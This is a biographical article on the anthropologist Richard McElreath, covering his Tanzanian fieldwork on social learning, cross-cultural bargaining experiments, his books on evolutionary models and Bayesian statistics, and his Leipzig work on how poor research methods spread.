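# Richard McElreath: career, books and papers on AI

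## How did McElreath become an evolutionary anthropologist and a professor at UC Davis?

Richard McElreath, born in 1973, is an American evolutionary anthropologist and a director at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology (MPI-EVA) in Leipzig, Germany. Anthropologists and economists know him for fieldwork and bargaining experiments in East Africa, and researchers in many other fields for a textbook on Bayesian inference, which uses data to update how plausible each possible explanation is. On his institute page, *Richard McElreath*, he calls himself "an anthropologist focused on the role of culture in human evolution and adaptation".

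### The theory he trained in

McElreath trained in a research programme that the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson helped to build in the 1980s. Boyd and Richerson treated culture as information that people acquire from one another, and a society as a population in which competing versions of that information circulate. They studied cultural evolution, the change in this information over time, using the concepts of variation, transmission and selection that biologists apply to genes. The comparison does not imply that genes cause cultural differences, or that culture always helps people pass on their genes.

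The process depends on social learning, which is learning influenced by observing other individuals or what they produce. Henrich and McElreath give the example of choosing mushrooms in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (2003). A person can find the safe kinds by tasting them all, which risks poisoning, or by picking what the neighbours pick, which takes little effort or risk if the neighbours are right.

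In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying need not make a population better off. In his model, the environment changes now and then, and each individual either learns alone, which takes effort, or copies somebody. When copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who have learned for themselves, so they get good information without the effort. As copiers multiply, they increasingly copy other copiers, and their information is more often out of date. Their average success drops until it equals that of the individual learners, and the mix then stabilizes. Individual learners do equally well however many copiers there are, so the population's average success at that point is the same as it would be with no social learning.

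Boyd and Richerson found two ways to avoid this result. People may copy selectively, learning for themselves where that is easy and reliable and copying where it is not. They may also build on what they copy, so that a group accumulates skills that nobody could invent in one lifetime. Henrich and McElreath think that humans do both, and that accumulation matters far more. They illustrate this with the Burke and Wills expedition, which set out to cross Australia in 1860 with camels and twelve weeks of food. Stranded on the way back, the explorers lived on bread made from nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people knew how to make safe to eat. The explorers did not, and Burke and Wills died of starvation and poisoning. A third man, King, survived because the Yantruwanta people took him in.

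Another question for the theory is why neighbouring cultures stay different when people marry, trade and move between them. If newcomers copied at random, the cultures would blend. Boyd and Richerson showed that differences can last if migrants and their children prefer whatever behaviour is most common locally. McElreath did fieldwork in Tanzania to study whether real people do this.

### Emory, UCLA and the Usangu Plains

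McElreath earned a B.S. in anthropology and human biology at Emory University in 1995 and went on to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The Max Planck Society's biography, *Prof. (Univ. of California) Dr. Richard McElreath*, names Boyd as his doctoral supervisor. The entry *Richard McElreath, PhD* in Neurotree, a database of academic lineages, dates the supervision from 1995 to 2001 and gives the thesis title as "Culture and ecology of Usangu, Tanzania".

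Usangu is a plain of about 15,000 square kilometres in southwestern Tanzania. The Sangu, its largest ethnic group, were once wealthy cattle herders who raided their neighbours. Most now farm in the wetter south, while perhaps a hundred households still keep herds on the plains. This made Usangu a natural experiment in cultural evolution, because people with the same ethnicity and language lived by either farming or herding, and individuals kept moving between the two.

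McElreath published his main results in 2004, in *Social Learning and the Maintenance of Cultural Variation*. He began with a mathematical model. In it, the best behaviour for one's environment brings a benefit *b*, and any other behaviour brings nothing. Individual learning carries a penalty *c* and fails with probability *e*, in which case the learner falls back on what people did before. In each generation, a fraction *m* of the population moves to a different environment. McElreath worked out which mix of individual and social learning natural selection would favour.

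Copying becomes more common as individual learning becomes more error-prone or more of a burden relative to its benefit. It becomes less common as migration rises, because more of the people available to copy have habits suited to somewhere else. When one person in ten migrated, social learning was substantially represented under most combinations of burden and error. When three in ten did, individual learning completely replaced pure copying across much of the range.

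In the model, people should work things out for themselves when testing is easy and the results are clear, as in choosing the material for an axe. They should copy others when testing takes seasons of effort and many other things affect the result, as in choosing a crop. The model therefore predicts that migrants' attitudes will follow their own household's way of making a living on the first kind of matter and the surrounding community on the second.

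The anthropologist Robert Edgerton had earlier found differences between farmers and herders in four East African peoples. He had recorded where his informants lived but not who owned livestock, so he could not tell whether a farmer living among herders thought like a farmer or like a herder. To fill this gap, McElreath interviewed 169 Sangu in Swahili over nine months, 83 in the farming region and 86 in the herding region. He recorded the cattle owned by each person and by their father's household.

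McElreath asked people whether they would rather have many friends and few relatives, or the reverse. One herder told him that he would rather have "one brother than ten friends". In households with more than five cattle, 38 percent chose friends, compared with 64 percent in other households. The region a person lived in made little difference.

Respect for elders was also related to the household, but the childhood household mattered as well as the current one. Half of the people in the herding region said that a son should never tell his father he is wrong, compared with 31 percent in the farming region. Living in a household with more than five cattle roughly tripled the odds of this answer, and so did having grown up in one. A possible reason is that herders' sons depend on their fathers' animals for inheritance and for bridewealth, the payment a man makes to his bride's family.

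The answers about witchcraft showed the opposite pattern. McElreath asked people what a man would think had killed his ten cattle if they suddenly died. In the farming region 15 of 20 people answered witchcraft, compared with 8 of 30 in the herding region. A person's own cattle hardly affected the answer, but living among herders multiplied the odds of a non-magical answer by about eight. This fits the model, because most individuals can't find the true cause of an animal's death and so have good reason to rely on the opinion of those around them.

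The witchcraft result is the most striking of the three but rests on the fewest interviews. The model's success on the topic of respect for elders is less impressive than it looks, because McElreath thought the topic could plausibly be classed as either easy or hard to learn about alone, so he had no sharp prediction to test. He also listed two rival explanations that his data could not exclude. People might hold the majority view on witchcraft because their neighbours punish dissent, and new farmers might imitate other farmers, in which case the answers about friends would also come from copying. He claimed only that local circumstances and cultural transmission can each explain cultural differences, depending on the problem people face.

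### Bargaining in 15 small-scale societies

While he was still a doctoral student, McElreath joined the project that made him known outside anthropology. In 1996 Joseph Henrich, another of Boyd's students, had found that the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon bargained very differently from university students. To find out whether the Machiguenga were an exception, a research network of the MacArthur Foundation brought twelve fieldworkers and several economists to UCLA for three days in November 1997. The group adapted laboratory games for remote places and for players who could not read. The fieldworkers then took the games to their own sites, and McElreath took them to Usangu.

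The main tool was the ultimatum game. The experimenter gives a sum of money to two players who don't know each other's identity. One player, the proposer, offers a share to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this should offer the smallest amount possible. But students most often offer half, their average offer is between 40 and 45 percent, and they refuse offers of 20 percent about half the time.

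*In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, gave the first report, and their *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005) gave a fuller one. The players were foragers, slash-and-burn gardeners, nomadic herders and small farmers in 12 countries. 564 pairs played once each, for a day's wages or more. Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. (The table in the 2005 paper gives a range from 25 percent for the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 percent for Lamalera.) Refusals varied as widely. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, many of them low. The Hadza of Tanzania refused 24 percent of theirs, and the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half.

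The team concluded from this that the textbook model of purely selfish players failed in every society, though in different ways. The group a person belonged to predicted what they would do, but age, sex, wealth and schooling did not do so consistently. Average offers were higher in groups whose economies rewarded cooperation beyond the family and in groups whose members dealt more in markets. In 2001 these two features together accounted for 68 percent of the variation in average offers between groups. In 2005 the figure was 47 percent, using a broader index that combined markets with settlement size and political complexity. The sample of groups was small, and the fieldworkers had ranked the groups by standing in a line and changing places until everyone agreed, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The team also said that it could not tell which way the causation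 ran.

In McElreath's own results, Sangu farmers offered 41 percent on average and Sangu herders 42, but the farmers refused 5 of 20 offers and the herders only 1 of 20. The difference was puzzling because many Sangu switch between farming and herding during their lives. He and Henrich also tested whether proposers were generous because they feared the risk of a refusal. They gave Sangu players, and Mapuche farmers in Chile, a series of choices between gambles. Both groups liked risk, and how much they liked it did not predict their offers.

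In *Economic Man – or Straw Man?*, a commentary on the 2005 paper, the economist Ken Binmore argued that the results fit the way game theorists already think about social norms, and that the authors had attacked a caricature of economics. The authors had already written in 2001 that economists need not abandon the rational-actor framework. They were challenging the narrower assumption that people care only about their own material gain and that their preferences do not depend on the society they live in.

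Jiménez-Buedo (2026) makes a deeper criticism in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*. She disputes the idea that the ultimatum game is a "social thermometer" that works across cultures. Thermometers give comparable readings because people spent a long time refining the instrument and the concept of temperature together. She argues that experimenters have never settled whether the ultimatum game measures generosity, fairness or sensitivity to norms, and have no shared standard for comparing a Machiguenga offer with a Californian one. She would still use the games to test hypotheses and explore behaviour.

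Henrich and colleagues had answered part of this in 2005. Procedures did differ between sites. Some fieldworkers explained the rules to a group and others to individuals, and in Lamalera the stake was cigarettes. But there were also large differences between groups tested by the same experimenter with the same procedure. Henrich recorded average offers of 26 percent among the Machiguenga, 34 percent among the Mapuche and 48 percent among UCLA students. Another fieldworker found 25 percent among the Quichua and 43 percent among the Achuar, who live side by side and intermarry. Henrich and colleagues acknowledged that they could not entirely rule out an effect of the experimenters.

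This is a good defence of the claim that groups behave differently, but it does not address what the game meant to the players. On that question, the researchers' own interpretation helps their critic. They suggested that players asked themselves which familiar situation the game resembled. The Orma of Kenya, playing a related game about contributions to a common fund, named it after the *harambee*, a village collection for a school or a road. In New Guinea, a large unsolicited gift puts the receiver in debt, which would explain why people there refused generous offers. If players in different places understand the game differently, their percentages do not measure a single quantity called fairness.

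### Berlin, Davis and the second round of games

McElreath spent 2001–2002 as a postdoctoral researcher in Berlin, in the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's department at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. He worked on bounded rationality, the study of how people decide with limited information, time and ability to calculate. This was closely related to his work in Usangu, where copying the neighbours was a low-effort rule for people who could not work out the answer.

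In 2002 he became an assistant professor of anthropology at the University of California, Davis, where Richerson taught. He, Richerson and Mark Lubell won two US National Science Foundation grants, $80,000 in 2004 and $140,000 in 2005, to study cultural change in "laboratory microsocieties". Such work was needed after the Usangu study, where McElreath had written that definitive tests usually call for controlled experiments. Davis promoted him to associate professor with tenure in 2006.

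The games project meanwhile went into a second round, with McElreath among the leading authors. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, which Henrich, McElreath and colleagues published in *Science* in 2006, covered 1,762 adults in 15 populations. They added a game in which a third person watches one player divide money with another and can pay to have the divider fined. In every population some people paid to punish, and they did so more often as the division became more unequal, but the amount of punishment varied greatly between populations. Populations that punished more also gave more in the dictator game, in which the receiver cannot refuse the offer.

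The second *Science* paper, *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), again covered 15 populations. The team measured involvement in markets as the percentage of calories that people bought, an improvement on the rankings used in the first round. Populations that bought more of their food made more equal offers, and larger communities punished more. Members of world religions also made fairer offers, although not on every measure. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, a review of this research, counts 24 societies across the two rounds. It also cites later work in 57 Ethiopian communities, where markets and fairness were again linked. Because customary rights tie the members of these communities to their land, this result is evidence against the idea that fair-minded people simply move to where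 the markets are.

The games involve cash and strangers, so the results don't rank societies by kindness. Henrich argued in an essay for Evonomics that people in small-scale societies who make low offers are favouring their families and local networks over strangers.

For the second round McElreath moved to Isanga, a village of about 8,000 people a mile from the city of Mbeya. In the earlier work, individual wealth and schooling had not predicted behaviour, but perhaps only because the people at most sites were too much alike. He chose Isanga to test this because it had subsistence gardeners, shopkeepers, nurses and government employees from many ethnic groups. In *Cooperation and Punishment in an Economically Diverse Community in Highland Tanzania* (2014), McElreath reported average offers of 38 percent in the ultimatum game, 36 percent in the dictator game and 32.5 percent in the game with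 a third-party punisher. Third parties fined an offer of 40 percent about a quarter of the time, and lower offers at least half the time.

Income, wealth, education and dealings with markets still explained very little. Effects that looked strong in an ordinary regression almost always vanished when McElreath resampled the data thousands of times to check whether a few unusual people had produced them. The earlier failure was therefore probably not due to a lack of variety within the sites, though he allowed that errors in measuring the individual variables might have caused it. Why markets should matter between societies but not between neighbours remained unexplained.

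At Davis he also supervised doctoral students who worked on irrigation in southern India and on migration from Tonga. He completed two books there, one on mathematical models of social evolution and one on Bayesian data analysis. He became a full professor in 2014 and chaired evolutionary anthropology in 2014–2015. According to *Richard McElreath*, a biography by the training company Statistical Horizons, he spent 15 years in the department before he left for Leipzig in 2015. His CV puts the figure at 13 years and lists the Davis professorship until 2018, which means he held posts at Davis and Leipzig simultaneously for three years.

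## What do his two books teach?

McElreath's two books teach researchers to write down the process they think is at work before drawing conclusions about it. In *Mathematical Models of Social Evolution*, McElreath and Boyd (2007) apply this to theory by turning assumptions about behaviour into equations and deriving what follows from them. McElreath (2020) applies it to data in *Statistical Rethinking*. He starts with an account of how the data could have arisen, then asks which versions of that account the data make plausible.

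### Turning arguments about behaviour into mathematics

McElreath wrote the 2007 book with Boyd, his former supervisor, for students and researchers in biology and the social sciences who rely on evolutionary theory but cannot follow its mathematics. In a cover endorsement, the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle writes that people in many human sciences use evolutionary arguments with only "a second-hand understanding" of how theorists derived them. The book has appendices on derivatives and random variables, problems at the end of each chapter, and solutions at the back. McElreath and Boyd wanted their readers to be able to follow journal articles and start building their own models.

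A formal model is a set of assumptions written as mathematics or code, so that anyone can work out the consequences and check them. *Not Just a Theory* (Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues, 2014) explains that evolutionary biologists can use such models, even before they collect data, to test whether a verbal argument is logically sound and to expose its hidden assumptions. A model cannot show that those assumptions are true. Models are especially useful for studying social behaviour, because an individual's success depends on what everyone else is doing, and the combined effect of many such choices is hard to intuit. Few people would have guessed, for example, Rogers's result that copying can spread through a population without making it any better off.

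McElreath and Boyd begin their chapter on animal conflict with the hawk–dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price devised. Two animals want the same resource, which is worth *v*. A hawk always fights for it, and a dove never does. When two hawks meet, each wins half the time and the loser suffers a cost *c*, so the average payoff is (*v* − *c*)/2. A hawk that meets a dove takes everything, and two doves get *v*/2 each. Jones (2008), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, a set of course notes for anthropologists, lays out the payoffs in this notation. For a prize worth 2 and a fight that costs 4, they are:

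| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| A dove gets | 0 | 1 |

Neither type can keep the population to itself. Among doves, a single hawk gets 2 from each encounter while the doves get 1 from each other. Among hawks, a single dove gets 0, which is better than the −1 that hawks get from fighting one another. (The payoffs are changes to an animal's baseline prospects, so they can be negative.)

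Let *p* be the share of hawks, and suppose that animals meet at random. A hawk averages −*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 3*p*, and a dove averages 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, and the population returns to that share from either side. If a tenth of the animals are hawks, hawks average 1.7 and doves 0.9, so hawks increase. If nine tenths are hawks, hawks average −0.7 and doves 0.1, so hawks decline.

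The same steps with letters instead of numbers give a share of hawks equal to *v*/*c*, as long as *c*, the harm from a fight, is greater than *v*, the value of the prize. Otherwise the whole population becomes hawks. The result also holds if there is only one kind of animal and each plays hawk with probability *v*/*c*, which is how *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchy* (2021) presents it.

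In the model, selection produces some restraint in fighting, but it leaves the animals worse off than if none of them fought. Their average payoff at equilibrium is one half, whereas in a population of doves it would be 1. If restraint evolved because it benefits the species, we would expect all the animals to be doves.

In their opening chapter, McElreath and Boyd ask, "Why not just simulate?" The hawk–dove game suggests one answer. A computer simulation with a prize of 2 and a cost of 4 would show half hawks, but every other pair of numbers would need a new run. The formula covers all pairs and shows that only the ratio of prize to cost matters. Simulation becomes more attractive for models with more parts, which the chapter soon introduces.

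An added strategy, the retaliator, behaves like a dove until its opponent escalates, then fights back. When Jones ran the three-way game from two starting mixtures, one population ended with one-third hawks and two-thirds doves, and the other with 69 percent retaliators and 31 percent doves. So the outcome depends on the population's history as well as the payoffs.

Another addition is ownership. Suppose some animals fight when they reached the resource first and give way when they did not. Two such animals never fight each other, and each averages 1 because each is the owner half the time. A hawk among them averages only 0.5, since half its encounters are with owners who fight back. A dove also averages 0.5. A convention of respecting ownership can therefore last without anyone to enforce it, even when owners are no stronger than intruders.

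Altruism is harder to explain than restraint, because helping reduces the helper's own reproduction. McElreath and Boyd start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. Cooperators die out if players meet at random, and can spread only if they meet one another more often than they would by chance. The book covers this general condition before kinship, which is one way to satisfy it.

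Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is now the cost to the helper, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. If help costs 1 and brings a benefit of 3, selection favours helping a full sibling (*r* = 1/2), because 1.5 is more than 1, but not a first cousin (*r* = 1/8), because 0.375 is less than 1.

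The remaining chapters cover reciprocity, communication, selection among groups, the ratio of sons to daughters, and mate choice. Most of this is standard evolutionary biology, but McElreath and Boyd also include non-genetic inheritance and social learning, and the mathematics extends easily to both. In the hawk–dove game, for example, hawks can become more common because they leave more offspring or because observers imitate whoever is doing well. Under simple assumptions, the equations are the same in both cases.

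Daniel Rankin reviewed the book in *Science* and recommended it to psychologists, sociologists and economists as well as biologists. He wrote that it achieves a lot with "little more than high school mathematics". The University of Chicago Press chose this extract from his review, and Nettle's endorsement is promotional text from the cover. Both show that specialists recommended the book, but readers can learn little from them about its weaknesses.

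### An alternative to the menu of tests

*Statistical Rethinking* grew out of dissatisfaction with how researchers learn statistics. Many courses teach students to choose a test by the form of their data, such as a t-test for comparing two groups, an analysis of variance for more than two, or a chi-squared test for counts in categories. The choice hardly depends on what produced the data. Bayesian Statistics, an online guide to the field, sums up McElreath's alternative as "Models, Not Tests".

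He compares statistical procedures to the golem of Prague, the clay giant of Jewish legend that follows orders without understanding them. A test produces an answer whether or not it suits the problem, and a researcher who only knows how to choose tests from a list can't build a new one when none fits. In his endnotes he credits the image to *The Golem*, a 1998 book about science by Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch.

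Another problem is that researchers typically test whether the data are compatible with no effect. Rejecting that possibility gives little support to any particular explanation, because many explanations predict some effect. McElreath had met this problem in Usangu, where he could use a test to confirm that beliefs about witchcraft differed between the regions, but not to find out why.

McElreath writes on the page for his 2023 course that "nothing much can be done" with data "until we say what caused it". He therefore asks researchers to begin with a generative model, a description of how the data could have arisen, including how they were measured. Bayesian inference then connects the model to the data. For each possible explanation, the researcher multiplies the prior, its plausibility before the data come in, by the probability of the data under that explanation. Rescaling the results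 to add up to one gives the posterior, the updated plausibilities.

In his introductory example, people estimate how much of the Earth is covered in water by tossing an inflatable globe. Whoever catches it notes whether a particular finger is touching water or land. In nine tosses, the finger touches water six times and land three times. The model assumes that each toss has the same probability *p* of landing on water and that no toss affects another. In *Rethinking Some Statistical Principles*, a reader's notes on the book, Pomponio (2025) writes out the resulting binomial formula, which gives a probability of 84 × *p*⁶ × (1 − *p*)³ for these data.

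Suppose *p* could only be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The formula gives probabilities of 0.021, 0.164 and 0.267 for the data. If the three values were equally plausible at the start, dividing each probability by the sum of all three gives posterior plausibilities of about 5, 36 and 59 percent. The most plausible value is 0.7, but 0.5 is far from ruled out.

The full calculation allows every value of *p* between 0 and 1 and starts with a flat prior, which treats them all as equally plausible. The posterior is then a curve proportional to *p*⁶(1 − *p*)³. It peaks at 6/9, the proportion of water in the sample, and its mean is (6 + 1)/(9 + 2), or about 0.64. The mean is a little lower than the peak because the flat prior affects it as one extra water and one extra land would. The whole curve is the answer, and the mean only summarizes it. The standard deviation is 0.14, so nine tosses leave a lot of uncertainty.

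A common objection to Bayesian methods is that the answer depends on the prior, which the researcher has to choose. In the globe example, suppose somebody is fairly sure that the Earth is half water, as if they had already seen ten waters and ten lands on top of the flat prior. After the same nine tosses, their posterior mean is 17/31, or 0.55, compared with 0.64 under the flat prior alone. With 60 waters in 90 tosses, the two means would be closer, at 0.63 and 0.66 respectively. When there are few data, the choice of prior matters, and the researcher has to state and defend it.

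More tosses would not correct a faulty model. If the catcher's finger tended to land on the Pacific, the posterior would keep narrowing around the wrong value. McElreath distinguishes the "small world" of the model, where the calculation is exactly right, from the "large world" where the researcher has to use the answer. On his homepage, he says his message is that with great care "we might not completely mislead ourselves".

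### From the globe to research problems

Realistic models have many unknowns, and their posteriors rarely have a neat formula. McElreath therefore has a computer draw thousands of values from the posterior and then count them. In the globe example, about 83 percent of the values drawn would be above one half, which is the plausibility that most of the surface is water. Stan, free software that takes a written description of a model and the data, draws the values using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the posterior as a landscape and simulates a particle gliding across it, so that the particle spends the most time where plausibility is highest.

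McElreath devotes much of the later part of the book to multilevel models, which are for data that come in groups. One of his examples is the survival of tadpoles in separate tanks. If a tank holds five tadpoles and all of them live, that doesn't prove that survival there is certain. A multilevel model estimates each tank's survival rate together with the variation among tanks, and pulls each estimate towards the overall average. The pull is strongest for tanks with the fewest tadpoles, because they provide the least information. The bargaining data were also grouped, with players belonging to different societies.

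Causal diagrams, which show variables as points and causes as arrows, help a researcher decide which variables to include. U.S. states with more Waffle House restaurants per person have higher divorce rates, but nobody thinks the restaurants cause divorce. The chain began in the South, where divorce is also more common. In the diagram, arrows run from region to both the number of restaurants and the divorce rate, and comparing states within a region removes the misleading association.

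McElreath shows that adjusting for every available variable can make unrelated things look related. For example, a panel might fund research proposals that are either newsworthy or trustworthy, when the two qualities are unrelated among all proposals. The panel rejects proposals that are neither, so any untrustworthy proposal it funds must be newsworthy. Anyone who studies only funded work will therefore find that newsworthy research tends to be less trustworthy. Statisticians call this collider bias, because the arrows from the two qualities collide at the funding decision in a causal diagram. The data alone cannot show which way the arrows point, so the researcher has to draw the diagram from knowledge of the subject. This is also the approach's main weakness, since a wrong diagram can lead to the wrong adjustment.

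The first edition appeared in December 2015 with 469 pages, and the second in March 2020 with 612. The second edition gives more space to causal inference, with examples that use dagitty, a program that works out from a diagram which variables to adjust for. According to its library record, it also has a new chapter on building a particular field's scientific models directly into the statistics.

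One example in that chapter is the relationship between height and weight. Earlier in the book, McElreath fits a straight line to it, which describes the data without using any biology. In the new chapter he treats a person as a cylinder whose width grows in proportion to its height. Weight should then rise with the cube of height, so a person twice as tall would weigh eight times as much. The cylinder is crude, but a researcher can see where it fails and improve it, which isn't possible from the slope of a straight line.

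Another part of the chapter, "Hidden minds and observed behavior", returns to social learning. Suppose children choose one of three coloured boxes after watching other children choose. If half of them follow the majority and half pick at random, two-thirds will take the majority's colour, because a third of the random choosers will also pick it. Counting choices would therefore exaggerate how many children conform. A better analysis specifies what each strategy would lead a child to do, then estimates how common each strategy is. This is the 2007 book's method with Bayesian inference added at the end.

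### Software, readers and the 2026 course

McElreath wrote "rethinking", a package for the statistical programming language R, to accompany the book. Users write out every assumption of a model line by line, including the priors, and the package either approximates the posterior itself or passes the model to Stan. The first edition's two main functions were *map* and *map2stan*, which the second edition replaced with *quap* and *ulam*. Writing out the assumptions suits teaching because it makes them hard to overlook, but it requires more typing, and the package is somewhat awkward to install.

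Some admirers of the book prefer other tools. Kurz (2026), in *Statistical rethinking with brms, ggplot2, and the tidyverse*, calls his book-length translation of the code "a love letter" to McElreath's text, but he fits the models in brms, a package with more compact formulas. *Statistical Rethinking colearning 2024* (2024), a study group's site, links to further versions of the code in Python and Julia.

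Reviewers in statistics journals welcomed the second edition. Nathan Green, in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, recommended it to statistics students "both old and new" and praised its accessible style and humour. Abhirup Mallik, in *Technometrics*, said it encourages readers to appreciate the assumptions behind familiar methods. He suggested it as a supplement to a graduate course or a refresher for practitioners, though one university course in Bayesian methods uses it as the main textbook. The publisher quotes both reviews as praise on its page for the book, so they are a favourable sample.

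The International Society for Bayesian Analysis gave the second edition its DeGroot Prize for 2023, announced at its 2024 world meeting. The society judges books on their novelty, thoroughness, timeliness and importance. In *Book Review*, a data science manager who blogs as Dave wrote that he had learned at least as much from the first edition as from his master's degree in statistics.

McElreath also posts his lectures online for free and has recommended them to people who hate statistics as much as he does. The best available figures for their use come from GitHub, a site for sharing code. By April 2025, users had given the 2022 course materials 4,109 stars, which mark projects they like or want to find again, and had made 442 copies. These figures show wide interest but don't measure how many people finished the course.

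The second edition was still current in March 2026, according to McElreath's homepage. The course has changed more recently. Barrett (2025) taught a version of it in *Statistical Rethinking (2025 Edition)*, and a new lecture series, *Statistical Rethinking 2026* (2026), followed. Its lecture titles include an introduction to "Bayesian workflow", multilevel models, and item response models, which estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions from test answers.

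McElreath is the third of eleven authors on a newer book, *Bayesian Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2026). It covers the practical work that textbooks and published papers tend to leave out: building a model in stages, finding out why it fails to run, and checking it against invented data. In the globe example, a researcher could draw a true value of *p* from the prior, simulate nine tosses, run the analysis, and repeat this thousands of times with new draws. If the analysis is sound, its 90 percent intervals should contain the true value about 90 percent of the time. This check would often reveal an error in the code before the researcher had used any real data.

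## What has he done as a director in Leipzig?

In Leipzig, McElreath has run a department that studies the role of culture in human evolution, and he has become an outspoken critic of how scientists do research. In his best-known work on unreliable research, he and the cognitive scientist Paul Smaldino treat scientific methods as habits that researchers copy from one another. He has also finished the second edition of *Statistical Rethinking* and co-written two papers on AI.

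### The directorship and the department

Unlike a university professor, a Max Planck director has no degree courses to teach, and has a long-term budget and the freedom to choose a research programme and staff. A university usually appoints a successor when a professor leaves, but a Max Planck department may close when its director leaves. According to the institute's web page *Departments and Groups*, MPI-EVA closed its linguistics department in 2015 and its department of developmental and comparative psychology in 2018, when their directors retired.

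McElreath's department opened in August 2015. In *MPI-EVA has a new director* (2015), the institute announced that the department would investigate the role of culture in human evolution and adaptation by combining ethnographic fieldwork with mathematical models and advanced quantitative methods. He had combined these methods on a small scale in Usangu. The department states the same aim on its current page, *Abteilung für Verhaltensökologie*, and gives priority to longitudinal studies, which follow people over time. Such a study could record how people's opinions change after they move from herding to farming, which his Usangu interviews could not.

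The department has a group that designs databases and organizes computing and logistics for field sites around the world, according to *teams past and present* by Bret Beheim, one of McElreath's former doctoral students. McElreath writes that he spends much of his time helping colleagues connect theory with data analysis and study design.

The department also studies other animals. By May 2025 it had reported that chimpanzees learn when to use some of their calls, with parallels to how people learn words. Its researchers have studied great-tailed grackles, American birds whose range has expanded rapidly. They identified exploration and dispersal as key traits in the expansion, and found that birds' behavioural flexibility was related to how much they explored. Another team developed a tool for modelling how populations changed when prehistoric people took up farming. In spring 2025 the institute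 presented the tool as a potential standard for the field. Oleg Sobchuk has won a European Research Council grant to study how European literature evolved over 200 years.

The department was still active in 2026, when McElreath was one of seven directors at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology. The institute had 655 employees at the end of 2025, including guest scientists. Its managing director was Johannes Krause. McElreath's CV doesn't list a term in that post, but it lists hardly any administrative duties after 2015, so he may have held it at some point. Leipzig University made him an honorary professor of human evolutionary ecology in 2018. He is also the speaker of the Leipzig School of Human Origins, a doctoral programme based at the institute and the university.

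### How bad methods can spread among honest scientists

Smaldino had worked with McElreath as a postdoctoral researcher, studying how populations of scientists make discoveries. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) asked why researchers keep using poor methods after decades of warnings from statisticians. They argued that the cause is largely what science rewards, while the statisticians had treated the problem as a misunderstanding.

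They argue that research methods spread among laboratories by cultural evolution. Some methods lead to more publications than others. Scientists who publish more are more likely to get jobs and train students, who learn their methods, and researchers elsewhere imitate them too. Methods that produce many papers therefore spread, whether or not the papers are right, and this can happen without anyone cheating or noticing.

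To check the logic, Smaldino and McElreath built a computer model of 100 laboratories. Each has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, and a power, *W*, which is the probability that it detects an effect that really exists. Effort has a benefit and a cost:

- It lowers the false-positive rate, the probability of "finding" an effect that does not exist. This rate is *W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).
- It slows the laboratory down. In each time step, the probability of starting a study is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*.

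One new idea in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result about a new idea and no negative ones. With power at 0.8, the formulas give the following averages for one laboratory over 100 time steps, if it tests only new ideas:

| Effort | Studies started | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
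| 15 | 76.5 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

In the model, the least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as many findings as the most careful one. It also publishes slightly more true findings, because it runs more studies, but these are far outnumbered by false ones. Its lead in true findings depends on the model's simplifying assumption that effort protects only against false positives. In real research, better measurements would also help a laboratory detect true effects.

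After every time step, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten again, and the one with the most credit from publications founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with occasional small changes. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation for a million steps, 50 times per set of conditions.

When they held effort constant and let power evolve, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, so that each laboratory confirmed every idea it tested. They considered this unrealistic because no research group could get away with it. When they instead held power at 0.8, as if institutions were enforcing it, and let effort evolve, effort fell sharply and false findings increased.

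### Evidence from real research

Smaldino and McElreath document the pressure to publish with figures for junior evolutionary biologists hired by the French research organization CNRS, who had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. It is harder to show that this pressure has selected for poor methods. They chose statistical power as a test case, meaning the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Studies with low power are cheap, and a researcher who runs many of them will get some publishable results by chance.

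The psychologist Jacob Cohen drew attention to low statistical power in 1962. To see whether researchers had responded, Smaldino and McElreath combined 19 recent reviews of power with 25 from two earlier analyses, one of them co-written by Gigerenzer, McElreath's former head of department in Berlin. The 44 reviews covered social and behavioural research published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. Power showed no sign of improving over the period.

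This is good evidence that advice alone did not fix the problem, but weaker evidence for natural selection. Power stayed low rather than falling, and researchers may choose small studies because large ones are expensive. The authors found the newer reviews by searching papers that cited one of the earlier analyses, and acknowledged that the result was far from a complete picture of any field. They called their evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

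### Why replication did not stop the decline

Replication, the repetition of earlier studies, can expose false findings, but it did not stop effort from collapsing in Smaldino and McElreath's model, even under generous conditions. Journals published every replication, and each was worth half as much as a new finding. If another laboratory failed to replicate a finding, the laboratory that had first published it lost 100 times what the finding had earned. When the two researchers fixed the share of replications at a quarter or a half of all studies, effort declined more slowly but fell to the same level.

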